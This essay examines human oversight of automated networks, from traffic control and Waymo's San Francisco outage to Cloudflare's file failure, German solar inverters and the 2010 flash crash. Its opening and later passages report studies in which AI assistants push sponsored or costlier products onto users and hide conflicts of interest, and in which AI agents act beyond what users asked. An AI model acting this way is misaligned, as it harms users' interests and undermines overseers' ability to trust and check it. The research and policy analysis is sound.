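Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested the first two interests against each other. They told 23 models to act as a flight-booking assistant and suggested favouring airlines that paid the deployer commission. Eighteen models recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, even though it cost nearly twice as much. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended the more expensive flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

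Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the test with two of the original models and ten open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the ten open-weight models' rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. This defence is easy for anyone who knows to use it, but it wouldn't necessarily protect people in a more vulnerable position. When the researchers told the same ten models to promote payday lenders, they did so in 958 of 1,000 conversations with users in financial distress.

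A table also helps only if it has the right columns. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses simulated shoppers to study a platform that steers purchases through the questions its assistant asks. For example, an app paid by a covered car park could ask drivers whether they want shelter from the rain, but not how far they can walk. It could then honestly recommend the car park based on their answers, even to someone who cared more about the walk.

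An agent with equal duties to two sides can still favor one without saying so. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and medium-sized models pairs of conflicting roles with equal authority, including buyer and seller. When asked directly, the models said the roles conflicted in 72% of cases, but they stated the conflict in only 22% of answers to ordinary tasks. In the buyer–seller pair, they sided with the buyer in 48% of answers and with the seller in 14%. A user could easily mistake a one-sided answer for neutral advice if the model doesn't mention the conflict. Another AI model judged the answers, so the exact shares are uncertain.

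*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers should have a legal duty of loyalty to users, much like a trustee's, and shouldn't let their interest in keeping people engaged override the users' interests. On this view, a conflict of interest breaches the duty even if it does no harm. Correcting one bad answer isn't enough, because the developer will make the next decision under the same conflict.

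Courts have begun to hear disputes between platforms and the developers of AI agents. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an assistant that shops on Amazon through customers' accounts. According to Country News' *Amazon loses ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, Perplexity replied that Amazon objected because agents "don't have eyeballs" to see its advertising. Amazon said the assistant created security risks and might not choose the best price or product.

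In August 2026 a federal appeals court lifted a temporary ban on Perplexity's assistant. The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judges thought the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, partly because the assistant worked through the user's own machine. The ruling wasn't final, covered only anti-hacking laws and left Amazon free to bring other claims, such as breach of contract. It also didn't decide whether the assistant has to put the user's interests before Perplexity's.

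### Evidence about a particular network

The dispute over a network's goals may be smaller than it looks. A city can run its traffic model with each set of weights that people seriously defend. If one plan comes out best under all of them, people need not agree on the weights. If the best plan changes, the city will know which disagreement it has to settle by a vote or some other procedure.

The city should then measure results separately for commuters, pedestrians, bus passengers and residents, and for richer and poorer people within those groups, because the average is 45 minutes under both the toll and the alternating scheme. Measuring before and after a trial, and comparing the results with similar streets that kept the old plan, would help show whether the new plan caused the change. Interviews could find people who no longer appear in the data, such as the man who stopped crossing the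 road.

Testers can give an AI agent the same request repeatedly and change one thing at a time: who pays commission, which offer arrives first, which question the assistant asks or which model represents the user. If the user's result gets worse when only the commission changes, the agent is putting the deployer's interests ahead of the user's. Testers need access to the agent's instructions and to real transactions, which the companies involved usually control.

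This can show who gains and who loses from the way a city currently weighs an hour of delay against a quiet night, but not how the city should weigh them. The city can then check whether the people who lose had any say in the decision.

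## Whether people can do the work each design gives them

Having a say in a network takes work. An operator has to notice a bad decision in time to change it. A participant has to compare options and choose, and a courier who thinks an instruction is wrong has to find somebody who can withdraw it. Central and distributed designs divide this work differently, and either can require more than people can do.

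### Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers often automate a job because they consider people inefficient and unreliable. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that the engineers still leave people the tasks they can't work out how to automate. In industrial plants, those tasks were usually watching the automatic controls and taking over when they failed.

Taking over from an automated system requires practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting in a few smooth steps, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Bainbridge argued that someone who has only watched the controls for a long time may be a beginner again, and has to take over when something has already gone wrong. People who ran plants by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm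 doesn't have that much time.

Watching is no easier, since experiments have shown that even a highly motivated person can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Good controls can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, if a sinking drain cover slows traffic through a junction a little more each week, and the program adds green time to make up for it, the queue looks normal until there is no more green time to add.

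Bainbridge thought the monitor's task is impossible in one respect. If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the person can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. And if the city bought the computer because its decisions were better than the operator's, the operator has little reason to trust their own judgement when the two disagree.

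Her suggestions included letting operators run the process by hand briefly each shift, or practise on a simulator. But no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training also has to teach general strategies. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

How much practice people get also depends on where the designer puts them. If each of a city's 100 junctions has a serious fault once in five years, a central control room deals with about 20 faults a year, while a technician who looks after one junction sees one every five years. The central operators stay in practice, but they may never have visited the faulty junction, which the technician knows well. The technician, however, may have forgotten the procedure since the last fault.

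### Checking an AI system's work

People who check an AI system's advice often follow it when it is wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a rating suggested by a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

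| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of those cases wrong. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the figures measure how people respond to what they believe is AI advice but can't be used to predict how often a real clinic would make mistakes.

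People can also check carefully and still miss a fault. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it contained a fault that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden faults while feeling highly confident, because they ran general checks that couldn't have revealed the problem. A traffic engineer could make the same mistake by checking that every light works but not whether an elderly pedestrian has time to cross.

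A medical trial had a better result. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported that 6.5% of the answers from AMIE, Google's medical AI system, contained clinically significant hallucinations, meaning false statements presented as fact. The cardiologists usually caught these, and their assessments had fewer errors overall when they used AMIE. They had two advantages that an operator watching hundreds of junctions lacks. They were judging the kind of case they treat themselves, and AMIE corrected its false statements when they asked about them.

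Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and add that an agent could become more likely to repeat its mistakes if developers train it on approvals that people gave without reading. Mitchell and colleagues want agents to pause at important points, and employers to rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and keep them in practice at the work itself.

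### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis there. Many stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing. After hearing that some were blocking emergency vehicles, Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask that the cars leave the road immediately. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon. Tow-truck operators said they had spent hours removing its cars.

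Some experts suspected that the cars had lost contact with Waymo's remote staff, because the power cut also disrupted mobile networks. Three days after the outage, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* gave a different explanation. The company's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. But a car may occasionally send a request for a person to confirm that its choice is safe. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

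Waymo introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its service was much smaller, and says they worked in smaller power cuts. It has since promised to revise its emergency procedures, work more closely with the mayor's staff and update its training for emergency crews. It has also begun sending its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively, which moves decisions from the remote staff to the cars. On the night, however, the company relied on central control when it told its whole fleet to pull over and park.

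An invented example shows how fast such a queue can grow. Suppose a fleet has 500 cars, and each asks for help once an hour and stops until it gets an answer. The staff can clear 600 requests an hour, so they keep up. During a power cut, each car needs help six times per hour of driving. If the cars didn't have to stop and wait, they would send 3,000 requests an hour, and 2,400 would be waiting after the first hour.

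A waiting car sends no new requests, though, so the queue levels off. With 600 answers an hour for 500 cars, each car gets one every 50 minutes. It drives for ten minutes and waits for 40, so about 400 cars are standing still at any time. If the difficult junctions come up at random, about 380 cars stop within the first half hour. Even if the power then returned and each moving car went back to one request an hour, the staff would need about an hour and a half to clear the queue.

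Doubling the staff would still leave about 300 cars stopped during the power cut. Letting one answer serve every car that approaches the same junction would help more. The order of the answers also matters. Photographs from San Francisco showed some robotaxis blocking others, and the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that clearing such a jam could mean freeing particular cars first. He thinks this may be difficult for a company that treats each car as independent rather than as part of a larger system. Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith suspected poor management of the queue, but he also raised other possibilities, including that the cars had rejected the advice they received.

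### Too many decisions

Participants can also get backlogs when a network keeps asking them to choose. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with AI agents and computer files, and finds that weaknesses in users' review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent acted under automatic approval. Some users turn off all permission requests because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in one session. In 31 reports, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files.

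In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether setting rules in advance helps people prevent overreach. The 113 participants had no professional software background. Each supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, another relied on an AI model to review them, and the third set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

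The people who set rules blocked unwanted actions at a rate 20.1 percentage points lower than the people who decided every case, and 14.5 points lower than the automatic reviewer. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, even though nobody had requested those actions. The rules cut approval requests from 18 to about 11 per person, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them.

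The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show which feature caused the difference in results. Participants also had no real money or messages to lose. Still, the result weakens the assumption that letting people write their own rules is enough for a distributed design to protect them. They must also be willing to commit to an answer before they see the case.

A long record of approvals doesn't prove that someone trusts the agent, either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. One person refused several requests, then watched the agent try another approach and couldn't tell whether it was still within the limit.

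### Work under a platform's software

Algorithmic management means using software to assign, price or monitor people's work, or to discipline them. A courier managed this way has to follow instructions and also guess what the software will do next, such as which district will have orders at eight o'clock and whether refusing an order now will mean getting fewer later.

In 2025 Reuben Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford published an analysis of 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in Britain. Working with drivers and union organisers, they compared trips before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, in which software varies fares and pay from trip to trip. After the change, drivers' pay fell and Uber's share of fares rose. Drivers also spent more time waiting for jobs, their jobs and pay became harder to predict, and their earnings became more unequal.

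A comparison of two periods can't prove that the pricing caused all of this, because the number of drivers and the demand for rides may also have changed. Drivers who share their records with researchers may also differ from other drivers. But the study shows how much work it takes for the people being managed to find out what is happening to them. The company sees everyone's trips, but each driver sees only their own, and can't tell from these alone whether a drop in income came from bad luck, a quiet month or a change in the software.

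Uber drivers choose when to work, but the freedom to log off gives little control to a driver who needs the money that evening.

### Many hands

People may do less when they know that others could act. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms, then played a recording in which one speaker seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility.

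A second reviewer can therefore make a network less safe. If one person catches 80% of errors, two people who work independently and just as carefully should catch 96%. If each relies on the other and catches only half, together they catch 75%, less than one careful person alone. The aircraft-carrier crews avoided this problem even though up to a dozen people listened to each engine setting, perhaps because each had a clear duty to speak up.

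The problem of many hands is that when many people contribute to a failure, it is hard to hold any of them responsible. When a robotaxi gets stuck at a dark junction, one person may have written the rule about asking for confirmation, another may have set the number of staff on duty, and a third may have answered late. The late answer is the easiest mistake to see, but the other two decisions made it likely. In *On the Transition and Migration of Flight Functions in the Airspace System*, Morris and Young expect almost all the operating risk in aviation to move to designers as automation takes over, particularly to those who test whether a design is safe.

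AI agents make responsibility harder to trace because different companies may build the model, turn it into an agent and put it to use. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that European law relies on these companies to pass information to one another, and that this doesn't solve the problem when responsibility is fragmented. Even if an agent control plane names an owner for each agent, that owner may not know how the model behaves.

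### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have tried to specify what control a person must have to be fairly held responsible. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons. The phrase still has no universally accepted definition. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

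A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would behave differently if their reasons were different. If a council decides that safe crossings matter more than fast traffic, for example, signals that track its reasons will give pedestrians more time. If the timings stay the same because nobody changed the formula, the signals don't meet the condition, even if an operator approves every timing.

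*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) explains a distinction that later philosophers added between proximal and distal reasons. Proximal reasons concern the action at hand, such as slowing down for a pedestrian, while distal reasons are broader plans and values, such as getting home safely. A system can respond well to one kind and badly to the other. For example, a car that stopped at a dark junction in San Francisco was responding to a reason for caution there, but not to the city's wish to keep its streets clear for ambulances.

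The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or runs the system understands what it can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it. That person does not have to watch every action. An engineer who knows how many requests the remote staff can handle and can change the confirmation rule before they fall behind could meet this condition. A reviewer with five seconds per case and no knowledge of the software probably would not meet it.

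The two conditions apply equally to central and distributed designs, but a different one is hard to meet in each. A central program may be easy to trace to an office but slow to respond to what residents want, while a hundred local programs may respond well to residents without anyone understanding what they do together. People who call for human control may also want different things. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) compared two new online communities in early 2026. Members who ran their own agents talked mainly about permissions and limits, while those on a forum about a social network for agents were more concerned with trust and identity.

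### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues, this means overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output and intervene. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output.

High-risk systems include AI safety components in road traffic and electricity supply, and software that assigns work based on workers' behaviour. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including those above, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other European safety laws already cover. The duties may not apply to many AI agents, because Gardhouse and colleagues find that most agents count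 as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk.

The requirements describe what an overseer needs to be able to do, but don't guarantee that anyone can do it. For example, a company can warn its staff about automation bias and still give them more cases than they have time to read. Mitchell and colleagues similarly object that official guidance in general rarely addresses whether people can realistically meet its demands at each decision.

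### Agents that act on one another

Oversight becomes harder when the result depends on what several agents do together. The number of pairs that might exchange messages grows from 190 with 20 agents to 19,900 with 200. Suppose one agent gives buses green lights on a street, and another sends cars down the same street to avoid roadworks. An operator could have good reasons to approve each decision, but the two together could cause a jam.

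Jeremiah Bohr argues in "Coordination transparency" (*AI & Society*) that rules written for human decision-making fail when the important results come from machines coordinating with one another. He says these rules create "governance illusions", in which a control screen suggests more power than its user has. He doesn't think a better screen would restore central human control. He proposes four measures that apply to the exchanges between agents: records of what they send one another, live monitoring of how they coordinate, points where people can intervene, and limits on what the agents may do together.

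In the bus example, a monitor could warn that two agents were filling the same street, and an engineer could pause their exchange. But someone still has to watch the monitor, so Bainbridge's half-hour limit applies again. Whoever programs the warning must also know which patterns are dangerous.

Baum and colleagues agree that reacting to an agent's actions has inherent limits. If a person approves each action, there is little point in having an autonomous agent, but if the person reviews patterns later, the harm may already have happened. They would have the person in charge do much of the work before the agent starts, by writing down its rules, values and limits, and when it must hand a decision back. That person would then inspect the results and revise the instructions. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's letters and meetings. She can't read every reply in advance,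 but she can forbid the agent to discuss unpublished work and require it to pass anything from a journalist to her.

They also argue that she must answer for what the agent does even if she wasn't at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. That gives an injured person someone to question, but making her answer seems fair only if she had enough information and time to write good instructions. In Yan's experiment, people who could set rules in advance mostly put off the decision, which is a warning for this proposal. It doesn't refute the proposal, because participants had only four broad categories and didn't revise their rules after seeing the results.

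The work could also go to people nearer the agents. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025) draws on interviews to argue that the departments that use agents must take more responsibility for them, although some central oversight will probably remain. The bus and roadworks departments would each know their own agent, but they would need to agree on how to manage the street they share.

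### Measuring a human role

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI systems in use, which found that 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate their work. Those people may not be able to affect the result. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) lists what they would need: a limit on what the agent may do alone, a checkpoint that suits the risk, an independent basis for their judgement, and real power to stop the action.

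A city can test whether operators are able to block proposals by having them refuse some harmless ones during an exercise and checking whether the traffic lights respond. It also needs to know how well operators tell good proposals from bad ones. If ten out of 1,000 proposed road closures are wrong, someone who approves all of them is right 99% of the time but stops none of the mistakes. The useful figures are the share of wrong closures that operators stop and the share of right ones they let through.

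Wrong closures may be too rare to measure in ordinary work. The city could plant some, but Bainbridge warned that operators will stop trusting a computer if somebody artificially raises its failure rate. A simulator avoids this, although people who know they are in a test may pay closer attention. Testers should include faults that trigger no alarm and ask operators how confident they are, because the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were often sure of code that contained hidden faults.

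The time to detect a fault means little unless the city compares it with the time before the fault does harm. The city should also measure the human workload on the worst day, not just the average one. Small differences between AI systems can greatly change that workload. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test in which two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when they worked alone. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

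The city could count how many choices a network presents to participants each day, and find out whether they understood what they approved. For managed people, the evidence is what happens after they object. A delivery company could compare couriers who refused a route with similar couriers who accepted it, and publish how much work each group received over the next month. It could also report how long appeals took, how many succeeded, and whether a successful appeal changed the instructions for anyone else.

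## How central and distributed networks have failed

Engineers call a failure a cascade when one part's fault causes others to fail in turn, as when Waymo's waiting robotaxis held up other cars in San Francisco. A cascade could also start with a jammed junction that backs traffic up into its neighbour, which then jams a third. In a common-cause failure, many parts fail together because they share a component, a rule or a flaw. For example, all 100 junctions in a city might go dark at midnight because they run the same faulty clock program, without any junction affecting another.

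Cascades and common causes need different remedies. Longer roads between junctions would give queues somewhere to wait, while clock programs from several suppliers would keep one faulty program from putting out the lights at every junction. Real failures often combine the two, so it helps to ask of each one what failed, how the failure spread, what the design expected of people and what people did.

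### An air traffic system that nobody could finish

In 1981 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, announced a programme to modernise its computers. The centrepiece was the Advanced Automation System, which would replace the hardware, software and workstations that controllers used across the country. According to Hilburn, Squires and colleagues, in *Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Advanced Automation System (AAS)*, the FAA expected in 1982 to spend $2.5 billion and finish in 1996. Its estimate rose to $4.8 billion in 1988 and $5.9 billion in late 1993. By 1994 some estimates had reached $7 billion, and important parts were running up to eight years late. That year the FAA terminated large parts of the original project and split others into smaller programmes.

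This was a failure of central planning in building a system. It bears on whether planners can specify in advance everything a large network will need. The new system never took charge of the country's flights, so its failure is not evidence about how well a single centre can direct aircraft.

These planners wanted the system to work 99.99999% of the time, which allows about three seconds of failure a year. Hughes and IBM spent four years competing to design it, yet the planners still gave too little thought to what users expected. The requirements for one major component changed more than 500 times in 1990 alone. As a result, programmers had to rewrite 150,000 lines of software, which cost $242 million, or about $1,600 a line. The FAA had expected to pay about $500 a line, already five times the industry average. Teams also skipped tests and wrote new software assuming that somebody had tested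 the old.

Hilburn and colleagues blame poor systems engineering (the discipline of specifying, designing and testing large systems). They say the methods were sound, but the people in charge ignored them or used them badly.

Bar-Yam thinks the methods themselves don't suit a problem like this. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), which he wrote with Nassim Taleb and others, uses air traffic control as its example of an environment whose conditions vary too widely for traditional engineering. On this view, the project failed because nobody could evaluate the risks of putting the new system into service. The paper also says the government abandoned the effort without changing any part of the old system. That seems too strong, since some elements survived in the smaller programmes.

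*Engineering Complex Systems*, by Norman and Kuras, lists four conditions that traditional engineering methods need. The engineers must know the desired outcome from the start, a single manager must control the resources, all changes must be introduced and managed centrally, and money and people must be free to move to wherever a problem appears. Norman and Kuras, who worked at MITRE, a non-profit company that does research for the American government, were writing about an Air Force operations centre assembled from more than 80 elements. Most of those elements had owners with other customers, so no one could impose a single design. The FAA's project did have a single owner, but with 500 changes a year to one component, it hardly had a known outcome.

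The traditional approach had succeeded before. A former MITRE employee recalls in Plexus Institute's *Moving from Complicated to Complex* (2019) that his division played a key part in designing the first automated American air traffic system, which became the world's standard in the 1960s. Bar-Yam could attribute that success to the earlier system being simpler, and his critics could attribute it to the builders being more careful.

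The 500 changes also fit both diagnoses. Perhaps managers failed to settle the requirements, or perhaps controllers couldn't know what they needed until they saw a version of it. The skipped tests are harder to blame on complexity, because a competent manager could have insisted on them. It also isn't clear that the project was a bad idea. Nelson (2024), who recalls working on its cost-benefit analysis, says in *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan* that Congress cancelled the project even though the analysis was favourable. Because a single failure can't separate the two diagnoses, researchers would need to compare well-managed and badly managed projects of similar complexity.

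### Evolution instead of a plan

In *When systems engineering fails*, Bar-Yam (2003) recommends keeping the conventional process for projects that aren't too complex and using evolutionary systems engineering for the rest. In this approach, several groups build competing versions at the same time and test them in the field. The versions that work best spread, and the groups learn from one another's results. A central body would still provide a common platform and set the rules of the competition, much as Apple does for developers of iPhone apps.

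Paying several teams to do the same work can be good value when nobody knows which approach will succeed. Suppose a city has five teams build new traffic signal software, and each has a 30% chance of producing something useful. If the teams succeed or fail independently, the city has an 83% chance of getting at least one useful program. But if all five rely on the same wrong belief about how drivers behave, their failures will share a cause, and five teams may do little better than one.

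Field tests are also easier to arrange for phone apps than for aircraft, because people stop using an app that annoys them, but a bad air traffic program could cause a collision before anyone withdrew it. Engineers could reduce the risk by running the new program beside the old one with live data and letting controllers compare the two before making the switch. That would reveal many faults, though it couldn't show how pilots would respond to the new program's instructions. It would also take longer, and engineers would have to keep the old system in good order throughout.

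### One file for every machine

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors. It is a hub, meaning a part of a larger network that other parts send their information through, so a fault there can make thousands of unrelated websites unreachable. This happened for several hours on 18 November 2025. In a post-mortem published the same day, Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a file that its own systems had produced.

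Some website owners want to keep out bots, programs that visit sites automatically. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each visit is to come from a bot. The model depends on a file that lists the features, or traits, it should consider. A database query generated a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare quickly sent it to its whole network because bot operators change their tactics fast.

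At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions to make it more secure. As a side effect, the query began to return duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the software that read it reserved memory for no more than 200. The duplicates pushed the list over that limit, and the software crashed instead of continuing without the new file. Visitors to customers' sites began to see error pages less than half an hour after the change.

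Cloudflare was moving customers to a newer version of its software, and both versions had trouble with the file. The newer one returned errors, while the older one kept running but gave every visit a score of zero, so customers who used the scores to block bots turned away real people. Customers on the older version who didn't use the scores noticed nothing. Running two versions changed how customers experienced the failure but didn't prevent it, because both versions used the same file.

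The design relied on Cloudflare's staff to recognise a bad file and stop it. An automatic test detected trouble at 11:31, and people began investigating a minute later, but the symptoms were misleading. Engineers were introducing the database change gradually, usually a sensible precaution, so only some parts of the database produced bad files. As a result, the network repeatedly failed and then recovered when a good file arrived. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's equipment, also went down by coincidence. This helped persuade some staff that they were under attack.

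At 13:05 Cloudflare's engineers reduced the damage by routing some services around the faulty software. They stopped producing new files at 14:24, nearly three hours after the first alarm, and by 14:30 they had sent out an older file that worked. A smaller cascade followed when people who had been unable to log in to Cloudflare's control panel all tried again, overloading it for most of another hour. All services were back to normal at 17:06.

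Customers had few ways to help themselves, because most couldn't log in to change their settings. Some bypassed Cloudflare instead. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies to ask afterwards, such as who had approved emergency changes and whether staff had moved work to personal devices. These workarounds can keep a business running, but they can also remove the protection it was paying Cloudflare for.

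Cloudflare has promised to check its own files as strictly as it checks customers' files, and to add more switches that turn a feature off everywhere. The checks address the fault directly. The switches would speed up the response, but they also give staff another way to change the whole network at once, so a mistaken use of one could do widespread harm. ThousandEyes, which monitors internet services, notes that Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December.

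Distributed safeguards would also help. Each machine could keep using its last working file whenever a new one failed to load. Cloudflare could send each file to 1% of its machines and wait five minutes before sending it to the rest. A bad file would then crash at most 1% of the network, but defences against a new kind of bot would reach the other 99% five minutes later than they do now.

### Solar panels that all obeyed the same rule

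Local decisions offer no such protection if every local decision-maker follows the same rule. The alternating current in Europe's grid reverses direction and back about 50 times a second, a frequency of 50 hertz. If power stations supply more than people use, the frequency rises. A solar installation's inverter converts the panels' output for the grid and can measure the grid's frequency on its own.

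Until 2011, German solar inverters switched off when the grid frequency reached 50.2 hertz. The inverter maker Danfoss says distribution network operators had set this rule, and that the solar industry had long pressed to remove it. The rule made sense when there were few panels, because switching them off reduced an oversupply of power, but by 2011 there were far more. The German economics ministry's *Grid-related ancillary services* cites a study which found that about 9 gigawatts could shut down at once on a sunny day. The continental grid is designed to withstand a sudden loss of about 3 gigawatts.

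The frequency would then have dropped sharply. Other small generators were set to disconnect if it fell to 49.5 hertz, which NS Energy describes as a second danger to the grid. If they had disconnected too, the shortage would have worsened, so a common-cause failure among the solar panels could have started a cascade among other generators.

The 50.2 Hz problem was a near miss. *Assessment of the System security with respect to disconnection rules* (2012), by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, reports that on 13 December 2011 the frequency rose to 50.16 hertz within half an hour, only 0.04 hertz below the threshold. This happened shortly before midnight, when no solar panels were generating, but ENTSO-E warned that a similar rise could occur by day, especially at a weekend.

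Decision-making was highly distributed. Hundreds of thousands of inverters each measured the frequency and acted without instructions. But they all used the same threshold, so their responses had almost no variety in Ashby's sense, and at 50.2 hertz they would have disconnected together, like a single very large power station shutting down.

German engineers considered ways to restore that variety. According to *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011) by FNN, the forum that writes Germany's technical rules for networks, inverters could reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose. Older models could instead have different shut-off points. Suppose 9 gigawatts of panels had thresholds spread evenly between 50.2 and 51.1 hertz. Each 0.1 hertz rise would switch off only 1 gigawatt, and that loss would tend to stop the frequency from rising further. The inverters also had to reconnect at a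 lower frequency or after a delay, because otherwise the panels could have switched back on together and caused the same surplus again.

Panel owners had to do nothing under the original design, but the repair required a good deal of them, since FNN counted about 315,000 installations that needed new settings. The government made the change compulsory in 2012. By August 2014, about 200,000 installations had been retrofitted, pv magazine (2014) reported. Work on one group of 90,000 installations had missed its deadline that May because network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers all had to take part. ENTSO-E's *Dispersed Generation Impact on Continental Europe Region Security* (2014) describes a similar programme in Italy.

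A central rule had made the distributed design dangerous, and it took a central order to correct this. According to an engineer quoted in pv Europe, solar installations in Germany have since 2012 reduced their output gradually instead of switching off.

### Five seconds that helped stop a crash

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 began in a market where thousands of traders and programs made separate decisions for their own or their owners' benefit. Share prices were already falling because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, an investment fund started using a program to sell about $4 billion worth of E-Mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

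The program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, its target for the next was 900. Fast-trading firms bought many of these and quickly resold them to one another, which raised trading volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep the contracts. If volume reached 20,000 a minute, the program's target rose to 1,800. The program used trading volume as feedback to adjust its sales, but volume turned out to be a poor measure of how much the market could absorb.

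According to the official figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the fund had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. In all, investors selling for longer-term reasons had sold a net 80,000, while longer-term buyers had taken only 50,000. Short-term traders had to absorb the difference, and few wanted to hold it for long. The selling spread to shares because traders who bought cheap E-Minis sold shares to offset them. Orders to buy SPY, a fund that holds the shares in the index, fell to a quarter of their morning level.

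A market of this kind depends on buyers stepping in when prices drop. Many people and programs withdrew instead. This was prudent for each of them, since they couldn't tell whether the prices were real, but it left fewer buyers for everyone else, much as each of Pigou's drivers added to the others' delay.

At 2:45:28 a central safeguard stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The Chicago exchange where the contracts trade used a program called Stop Logic to detect orders that could trigger a run of further sales. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades (IFM, 2011). Selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and prices stabilised and then began to recover.

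The contract hit its lowest price of the day just as the pause began, which suggests that the pause helped, but we can't know what would have happened without it. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51 while prices rose, so its orders alone can't explain the fall, which also depended on how few buyers there were. Drum (2010) quotes a newspaper summary of the official report, according to which market manipulation played no part. But in 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year, and how much he contributed to the crash remains in dispute.

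The market where the pause worked also had only one exchange, whereas shares traded on many. At about 2:45, a second shortage of buyers began in the share market, and a few shares briefly traded for a penny. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares whose prices moved too fast, but other exchanges had no such rule, so orders could go to places with even fewer buyers. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, said these differences had made the disruption worse.

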